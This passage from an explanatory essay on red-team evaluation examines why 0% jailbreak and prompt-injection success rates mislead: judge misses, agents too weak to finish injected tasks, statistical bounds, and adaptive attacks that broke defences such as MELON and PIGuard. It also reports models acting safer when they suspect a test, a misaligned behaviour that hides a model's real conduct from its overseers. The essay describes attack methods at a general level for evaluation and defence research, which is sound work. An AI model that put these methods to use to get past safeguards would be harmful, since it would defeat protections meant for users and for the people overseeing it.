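An attack can also make a harmful request harmless by rewriting it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a safeguard against this. An attack counts as successful only if the response is at least as harmful as the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gives to the original request. If the rewriting has removed the harmful part, the response will not be that harmful.

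### The jailbreak tax

A model may try to answer a harmful request and do it badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named and measured this loss of quality. It is hard to grade bomb instructions, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. If B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers, then:

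jailbreak tax = (B − J)/B

If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. Attacks that were similarly good at getting past refusals had very different taxes. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little, whereas having another model repeatedly rewrite the question reduced it by up to 92%. An ASR that counts any answer as a success would be nearly the same for these attacks.

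More recent evidence suggests that jailbreaks reduce the performance of stronger models much less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several of Anthropic's Claude models. The average performance loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. Many of the jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, which weaker models often fail to decode. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort did better on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

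The strongest attack, an automated one called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protects with special filters, the attack got between 92% and 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the filters.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases should not assume that jailbreaks make a model much less capable. That seems right for questions that test knowledge, and the newest models are more capable than Opus 4.6. The evidence is weaker for long tasks. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary experiment with an agent, the loss was 40%. The benchmarks also consist of multiple-choice questions, which are easier to grade than a plan for doing harm but don't directly test whether a model can write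 one.

### Successes that the judge misses

A judge can also produce a false 0% by scoring successful attacks as failures. Timm and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI used a language model to score each response for compliance, relevance to the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A response had to pass all three thresholds to count as a success. This makes false positives rare, but a real jailbreak counts as a failure if it misses any one threshold.

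To check the judge, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses. The judge wrongly counted 8 of the 354 failed attacks as jailbreaks (a false-positive rate of 2.3%) and missed 58 of the 246 real jailbreaks (a false-negative rate of 23.6%). It missed 11% of jailbreaks in the cyber domain and 33% in biology.

These misses matter more because a jailbreak had to succeed on at least 75% of a domain's requests to count as universal. If the judge misses a third of successes regardless of the attack, a jailbreak that works on every biology request will score only about 67% and won't qualify. The misses can't be quite that uniform, because the team found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. Still, they weaken the finding that its successor, Grok 4.5, had none in biology.

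The 23.6% figure may also be too low for the full test. For the two weaker models in the sample, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team chose similar numbers of responses that the judge had accepted and rejected. People found that 28% of the rejected responses (58 of 206) were real jailbreaks. If the judge rejected 90% of responses in the full test and the share of real jailbreaks in each group stayed the same, it would have missed about 72% of the real jailbreaks, because rejected responses would far outnumber accepted ones.

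The judge's miss rate is unknown for the strongest models. The sample included 100 randomly chosen responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none was a real jailbreak according to the final labels. This is direct evidence that successes against these models were uncommon, but it leaves no successes to test the judge on. People first labelled five of the GPT-5.5 responses as jailbreaks, then reversed all five decisions in a blind second review. The team reviewed only the cases where the first label and the judge disagreed, so any mistakes shared by both remain in the data.

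### Agents that fail at the attacker's task

A prompt injection can take control of an agent and still score 0% because the agent isn't capable enough to do what the attacker wants. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer by hiding malicious instructions in forum posts, chat messages and shared files. In early trials, GPT-4o often failed to find the page that contained the injection, so the researchers added a version of the test that starts with the agent on that page.

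Agents often tried to carry out the attacker's task and failed. Attempt rates varied widely, but the highest was 92.5%, whereas the highest ASR was 66.2%. Incompetence prevents harm only until agents become more capable. When Liao and colleagues later tested newer agents that had to navigate to the injection themselves, the attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% against Opus 4.6, which had better defences.

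A test can separate incompetence from resistance by reporting two rates. According to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), WASP, a benchmark for web agents, records how often an agent starts to follow the injected instructions and how often it completes the attacker's task. If the first rate is high and the second is 0%, the agent is probably not secure, although it may sometimes have noticed the attack partway through and stopped.

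The test environment can also prevent an attack from working. One WASP task asked the agent to comment on a software issue whose description contained the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent could post the comment without reading the description. In the paper's revised task, the right comment depends on the description.

Technical limits can have a similar effect. In *Heads of Security* (2026), a run that exceeded the length limit counted as a failure of both the user's task and the attacker's. This rule treats the two tasks equally, but if an injection sent the agent on a long detour, the run could look like a successful defence.

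Judging agents by their replies can both overcount and undercount harm. *GreyZone* (2026) notes that an agent may appear to comply without taking the action, or may cause effects that its reply doesn't mention. In an example from *INFUSE* (2026), a language-model judge called a Gemini 2.5 Flash run compromised because the agent's commands closely echoed an injected instruction, but a separate check found no stolen data and no harmful change to the files. The state of the environment is better evidence of whether harm occurred, while the agent's reasoning and commands are better evidence of whether it tried to cause harm.

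An agent that refuses all work will also score 0%, at a cost to its users that a later section takes up.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Some models' reasoning includes this suspicion, which lets researchers compare their behaviour with and without it.

*SayDo* (November 2026) tested whether models would carry out hazardous tasks, including some in which they controlled a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. But this is only a correlation, and suspicion may have been more common in more obviously dangerous tasks. In one episode, a model noted that the right answer might be to refuse, decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

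The summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no sign that it suspected a test. This is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and a summary can leave things out.

Experiments that change a model's reasoning are better evidence of cause and effect, but their results differ. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Aranguri and Bloom in which awareness of a test made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. It also describes experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. Both papers also mention that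 training a model on descriptions of safety tests can make it score as safer even if it never mentions being tested.

On this evidence, test awareness can lower an ASR, but the effect depends heavily on the model and the task. None of these results shows it turning a high ASR into 0%. Test awareness is probably a bigger problem in agent tests than in jailbreak tests, because fake emails and websites may reveal the test to an agent, while a real attacker's jailbreak can look exactly like a tester's.

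### Positive controls

Medical laboratories check that a test can detect a disease by running it on a sample known to contain the disease, called a positive control. Similarly, a red team that reports a 0% ASR should show that the same attacks, environment and judge produce a high ASR against a system known to be weak. Without that evidence, the 0% may only mean that the test is broken.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Carlini and colleagues, recommends several checks of this kind. It deals mainly with image classifiers, which an attacker tries to fool by slightly altering a picture. If the attacker may alter the picture without limit, the ASR should reach 100%, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. If this unbounded attack fails, the tester must be applying it incorrectly. Allowing larger changes should also never lower the ASR.

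The guide also advises testers to attack a similar model without the defence, defences that others have already broken, and deliberately weakened models. It warns that attacks very often fail only because the tester made a correctable error in applying them.

*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) shows how useful these checks can be. AI-Guardian was a published defence for image classifiers. In every plot in one figure of its evaluation, allowing larger changes to an image sometimes made the attack less successful, which should have been a warning that the attacks weren't working properly. A new attack reached a 92% success rate and reduced the protected model's accuracy to 0%.

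A tester can remove the obstacles to an attack on a language model one at a time, though this isn't an exact equivalent of allowing unlimited changes to a picture. In a jailbreak test, the tester could turn off the filters and then use a version of the model without safety training. In a prompt injection test, the user could directly ask a version without safety training to do the attacker's task. If the ASR is still 0%, either the agent can't do the task or the judge can't recognise that it has done it.

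*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds similar checks into an automated system for creating tests of AI agents. Before keeping a test case, the system checks that the agent can reach the injected text, that success would be observable, and that the success condition isn't already true at the start. A trial run must then show that the attack is achievable. This screening removes many false zeros, but it also selects for attacks that work, which may partly explain why most of the agent systems tested had an ASR above 50%.

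Timm and colleagues' results include a positive control. In July 2026, 1,000 randomly assembled attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Useless attacks or a completely broken judge therefore cannot explain the two zeros. However, the judge might still miss a successful jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because their harmful answers might be more guarded or less complete than Grok's. The two models' developers could test this by giving the judge harmful answers from versions without safeguards and counting how many it misses.

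## How much risk can remain after zero successes in a sample?

Even if the judge makes no mistakes and the same attacks work on a weaker system, a test can miss rare successes. A 0% ASR therefore only puts an upper limit on the true success rate. That limit depends on how many attempts failed and how much those attempts had in common.

### The rule of three

If every attempt independently has the same chance p of success, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely such a run of failures becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

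(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Doctors face the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a feared side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for that case. When p is small, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. This approximation is called the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975.

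| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper limit | Rule of three | Upper limit as odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 1 in 17 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 1 in 334 |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | 1 in 3,300 |

If the true success rate is at the upper limit, another n attempts have the same 5% chance of all failing as the first n did. An attacker who makes them therefore has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, however large n is.

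The true risk may be much lower than that, but even a much lower success rate can leave substantial risk. If the success rate is 0.1%, a test of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of finding no successes, and an attacker who then makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, a tester needs about 58 consecutive failures for each attempt the attacker can make, or about 5,800 for an attacker with 100 attempts.

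None of the 200 attempts in the Opus 4.6 coding test succeeded, so the upper limit on the success rate is 1.5%. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 among 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, so at most about 0.3% of the attacks that the same process can assemble would be universal jailbreaks. For a 100% rate, the formula gives a lower limit instead. Cisco's 50 successes in 50 prompts against DeepSeek R1 are compatible with a true rate as low as 94%, slightly below the 96% reported for Llama 3.1.

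*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for sample size. If a judge misses a share m of real successes, the upper limit on the success rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − m)), so a judge that misses half of them doubles the limit.

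### Why 1,000 attempts can be worth only 92

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely true. Attempts at the same goal share that goal's difficulty, and often an attacker or a prompt template too. After 99 failures at one goal, a tester learns very little about other goals from another failure at that goal.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an average. With m attempts at each goal, it is:

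design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intra-goal correlation. It is 0 if the outcomes of two attempts at the same goal are no more alike than those of two attempts at different goals, and 1 if all attempts at the same goal have the same outcome. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information.

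Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts at each of 10 goals, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 92 independent attempts. If all of them fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3.2% instead of 0.3%. More attempts at the same goals would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 10/0.1 = 100. Ten attempts at each of 100 goals would be equivalent to about 526 independent attempts.

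The 3.2% limit is rough because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no successes. With the same correlation, the limit is about 1.3% if the success chances follow a Beta distribution, and about 3.4% if some goals are impossible and all the others are equally hard.

A correlation of 0.1 may also be too low. For a Beta distribution, the correlation ρ equals 1/(α + β + 1). Feng and colleagues found that common jailbreaks often have α below 1 and β below 2, which implies a correlation above 0.25. At 0.25, the 1,000 attempts would provide only as much information as about 39 independent ones. However, those jailbreaks succeeded often, and the correlation could be quite different for a system that resists nearly every attack.

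A test with no successes can't be used to estimate ρ, because this correlation measures whether successes cluster on particular goals. Depending on ρ, the upper limit for the same 1,000 failures could be anywhere from 0.3% to 26%.

A tester can use a value of ρ from a weaker model that the same attacks did break, and disclose its source. It is safer to count goals instead of attempts. If the 10 goals are a random sample, we can say with 95% confidence that the same attack would break at most 26% of such goals within 100 attempts per goal. This bound holds regardless of how attempts at a single goal are related, but it is loose because the sample has only 10 goals.

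### Error bars and prior beliefs

Many evaluations calculate error bars from the central limit theorem, which approximates the uncertainty in an average with a bell curve. For an observed rate r, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), which is zero when r is 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this makes the result look certain. The usual standard error for clustered questions is also zero, because it too depends on differences between outcomes. The method also does badly on small samples at other rates. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

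Better methods give similar upper limits when there are no successes. After 100 independent failures, the 95% upper limit is 2.95% by the exact formula, 2.6% by the Wilson method and 2.9% by a Bayesian calculation that starts with every rate equally likely. Software often reports two-sided intervals, which raise the exact limit to 3.6%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson and Bayesian methods because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For a safety claim, the exact limit still seems preferable because it guarantees its stated confidence if the attempts are independent, and it is only slightly higher than the others when there are no successes.

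A confidence limit doesn't give the probability that the true rate is low. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believed before the test. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the distribution after n failures is Beta(a, b + n). The table shows what four testers with different priors would conclude from the same 100 failures.

| Prior belief about the success rate | Average estimate after 100 failures | 95% upper limit |
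|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely: Beta(1, 1) | 0.98% | 2.9% |
| More weight near 0% and 100%: Beta(½, ½) | 0.50% | 1.9% |
| Probably about 50%: Beta(5, 5) | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| Probably about 0.1%: Beta(1, 999) | 0.09% | 0.27% |

The optimist in the last row has in effect added 998 imaginary failed attacks to the 100 real ones. The pessimist in the third row might have seen half of all attacks succeed against the system's predecessor. Their disagreement shrinks slowly. After 10,000 failed attacks, the pessimist's limit is still about three times the limit that the first row's starting assumption would give.

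Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that treats every rate as equally likely, so that the data determine the result. This is a sensible default for a published figure. Anyone who reports a limit far below 3/n should explain what evidence besides the test justifies it.

### Forecasting from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether each response was harmful, which wastes information. Two requests may both get a refusal even though one has a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-hundred chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to forecast failures that did not occur in the test. (Feng and colleagues' forecasts can't do this, because if every attempt fails, their best fit is a system that never fails.)

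The method starts with the elicitation probability p of each query, which is the chance that one response to that query shows the harmful behaviour. It then converts p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores:

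log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries. Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by a constant. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase should multiply it by two thirds.

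| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

One response to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have given an ASR of 0%.

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model generated 100,000 queries about each, and the researchers calculated how likely several 2024 Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each query. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits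 a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than three on average. A developer can treat a forecast of failure as a warning, but the forecasts are too unreliable to rule failure out.

Calculating the probability of one fixed answer takes little compute, but it ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword that suggested the information had been given. Their forecasts for the worst query had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but extended to at most 10,000 queries. Keyword matching is also imprecise, since a warning can contain the same keyword.

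### When the forecast fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecast: that the line stays straight up to deployment scale, and that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures.

The second assumption can fail even if the test is a random sample. In one of the paper's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line reflects only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

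Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This result is a stronger warning than the password game because nobody designed the prompts to make the forecast fail.

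Checking whether the line is straight is also hard. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that estimates of how the extremes behave easily produce false positives, and proposes checks an estimate should pass before anyone relies on it.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its worst scores fall on the line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training against a score can make the score misleading, so they also sampled 8,064 longer responses from a trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training. By the rule of three, the leak rate could still be about 0.04%, or higher if responses to the same prompt are correlated. They have tested the approach only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

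### Making rare failures common enough to count

Another approach is to sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create this version by altering the model's internal activity so that it refuses less. They then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If half the unsafe model's responses are harmful, and each harmful response is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe model as under the original, the estimated risk is 0.05%.

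This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. Ordinary sampling would need 30,000 responses without a single success to show that a risk was below that level.

To check the method, Angell and colleagues also sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered once, choosing the most likely word at each step, and to 74.0% at least once in the 10,000 random samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The judge can mistake harmless responses for harmful ones, and these errors accumulate over so many samples. However, the much lower result for Olmo suggests that they don't explain most of the increase for Llama, unless the judge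 makes more mistakes on Llama's responses.

Paraphrasing a request, with no attempt at a jailbreak, often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the risk rose from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who samples one wording thousands of times may therefore learn very little about the risk from other wordings with the same goal.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to accurately forecast the worst risk among unseen queries. But they had randomly split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests between the test and the simulated deployment, so most of the "unseen" queries were rewordings of requests already in the test. The risk from entirely new requests would be harder to forecast.

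Importance sampling can also produce a false zero. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the estimate becomes unstable or collapses if the unsafe model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original model does produce. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one method, which searches for inputs that trigger a failure, often finds none for the rarest failures and so estimates their probability as zero.

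Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of a second one, and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished responses where the model's internal signals suggest that harm is likely. This helps because failures are often concentrated, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found on benchmarks that models have nearly solved. Liu's and Angell's methods both need access to the model's internals, so developers can use them on their own models, but an outside red team with only chat access cannot.

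### Outside the sampled distribution

These bounds and forecasts apply only to the distribution of attacks that the tester sampled. The 1.5% limit for Opus 4.6 may be correct for the coding environment, but it doesn't apply to the graphical interface, where 17.8% of single attempts succeeded.

Making the test resemble real use more closely doesn't fully solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases if the deployment is large enough. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. They checked their forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test.

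An attacker has no reason to sample at random. Suppose one attack technique in a million always works and the rest never work. A tester who tries 10,000 random techniques has a 99% chance of finding nothing, and will correctly conclude that fewer than 0.03% of techniques work, but an attacker who adapts to the system and finds a working technique will succeed every time.

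## Why does 0% so often collapse when the attacker adapts?

A static attack tests a defence against what attackers did before the defence existed, but not against an attacker who has studied it. Researchers took years to learn this with image classifiers, and largely had to relearn it with language models.

### How researchers broke the image defences

An adversarial example is a picture changed so slightly that a person would not notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually look for one by calculating the gradient, which describes how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. They nudge every pixel in the direction that increases the error, recalculate the gradient, and repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

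*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's paper claimed, without mathematical proof, that it withstood an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven of the defences worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. The 2018 study's attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partially, within the original papers' limits on how much an attacker could change a picture.

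A defence can stop an attack algorithm without removing the weakness. Suppose, for example, that a defence rounds the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, to the nearest multiple of 10. Raising a pixel from 51 to 52 makes no difference, because the classifier receives 50 either way. The gradient is therefore zero, and an attack that follows it never changes the picture. But raising the pixel from 51 to 56 changes what the classifier receives from 50 to 60. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist, but the attacker can no longer find them in the usual way.

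The attacker can get around this by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient. If g is the rounding step and f is the classifier, the defended system computes f(g(x)) for a picture x. Since g(x) is always close to x, the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

This approximation is slightly wrong at every step but accurate enough over many steps. Some of the other defences altered each picture at random, which made any single gradient unreliable, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random alterations. After the attacks, four of the seven defences classified no pictures correctly when used on their own, and the other three classified 5%, 9% and 55% correctly.

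The other two defences used adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. The better one got 47% of pictures right under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict its creators' claims. So attackers could already beat the most durable of the nine defences about half the time.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a useless gradient. One is that an attacker without access to the classifier does better than an attacker with full access, which should be impossible if both attacks work properly. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because the five signs do not cover every case.

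### Why testing one's own defence adaptively was not enough

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of image-defence papers that included tests with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked 13 recent defences from top conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and got past all 13. Most gave no more protection than an ordinary classifier.

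The original tests often missed working attacks because researchers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed. In other cases, the attack maximised a quantity that was a poor proxy for success, so even finding the maximum might not have broken the defence. The attacks that later succeeded were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only well-known tools.

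Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate a variety of ideas, so we can't infer from their result what share of all defences would fail. But they didn't choose them for being weak, and it is striking that all 13 failed. The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single attack would have worked on every defence.

The problem remains unsolved for images. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, protects only against the kind of change used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Some defences come with a proof of robustness, but it typically covers only changes even smaller than those a person would miss.

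### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, extended the earlier papers' work on image classifiers to language models. It covers 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with originally reported ASRs near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the ASR above 90% for most of the 12.

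The 12 defences work in four ways. Three add instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate detector to filter what the model reads or writes. The last two rely on a secret, such as a test that the attacker doesn't know about.

The attacks also fall into four families, which all repeat the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them:

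- gradient-based attacks, which adapt the image method to text and are still unreliable;
- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for progress;
- search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising earlier attempts;
- people, in this case more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers used whichever attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence, and checked the successful attacks by hand. Reinforcement learning attacks reached a 98% success rate against one of the prompting defences and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks. The search attack raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, from a reported 2% to 96%.

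The table gives results for the defences tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents. The ASRs are per scenario, and the search attack could make up to 800 queries in each.

| Added defence | Static ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
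| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON (secret test) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static ASR for GPT-5 Mini was 0% in every row, including the one with no added defence. A test of a new defence using only GPT-5 Mini and the benchmark's static attack would therefore have produced an ASR of 0%, but the defence would not have been the cause. The search attack succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

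PIGuard was the main exception on Gemini, at 71%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, so some of its resistance probably comes from blocking text the agent needed. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack, and some defences seemed to help it. The researchers expect that a larger budget would break those combinations too. Their other results make this plausible, but they haven't shown it.

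As a group, people did better than the search attack. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in each scenario. This comparison favors the people, because it pools the attempts of up to several hundred contestants but counts only a single run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

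People beat MELON too, although no more than 2.4% of their submissions succeeded on any of the six models in the contest.

### Eight defences for agents

A few months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on an agent based on Vicuna 7B and six of them on an agent based on Llama 3 8B, using 100 prompt injection scenarios. Adaptive attacks had an ASR above 50% against every combination of agent and defence they tested. With no defence and no adaptive attack, the Llama agent's ASR was only 9%.

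Experiments by Zhan and colleagues help separate the effect of adapting from the effect of using a stronger attack. One defence blocks text that looks like gibberish, which the GCG method tends to produce. When the researchers optimised strings against the undefended Vicuna agent and then switched the filter on, the ASR was 24%. When they also optimised the strings to look natural, it was 76%. Another defence rewords everything the agent reads. On the Llama agent, strings made without that defence in mind succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 54% for strings designed to survive rewording.

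The study is good evidence that static tests overstate protection, but weak evidence of how a well-defended commercial agent would do. It used two small, old models, gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defence, and did not test defences in combination.

### Would real attackers do as well?

The main objection to this research is that the attackers had large budgets, expert knowledge and often full details of the defence, advantages that most criminals lack. A defence that loses to these researchers might still stop nearly everyone else, just as a bicycle lock that a professional thief can open still prevents a lot of thefts. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) similarly asked whether image-classifier defences that insiders had broken might still work against weaker attackers.

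*The Attacker Moves Second* replies that it aims to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence and not the limits of one particular attacker. A defence may legitimately rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does. But that amount has to be more than current technology can deliver, which is far more than a day on a cluster of ordinary processors.

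Ignoring the resources an attack requires is reasonable when deciding whether to call a defence secure, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to know whether the defence is worth having.

The evidence also weakens the objection. In the AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries before the search attack's first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the combination of model and defence. The contest participants did not know which defence they faced, if any, although they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions.

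Knowing how a defence works does help the attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. On one model, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time with a full description. The search also had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker usually would not have. A less informed attacker would probably succeed less often against these defences, but still far more often than the 0% originally reported.

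Many attackers do just copy what has worked before. PIGuard cut the success rate of static attacks on Gemini from 30% to 0%, and *The Attacker Moves Second* acknowledges that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. If a company's agent faces mostly copied attacks, a detector could prevent a lot of harm.

How long this protection lasts depends on whether attacks spread. If one expert finds and publishes a universal jailbreak, anyone can use it without any budget or inside knowledge. An attack that depends on the details of one company's agent is much less useful to other people, so the typical attacker's skill matters more in that case.

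### One zero over time: Constitutional Classifiers

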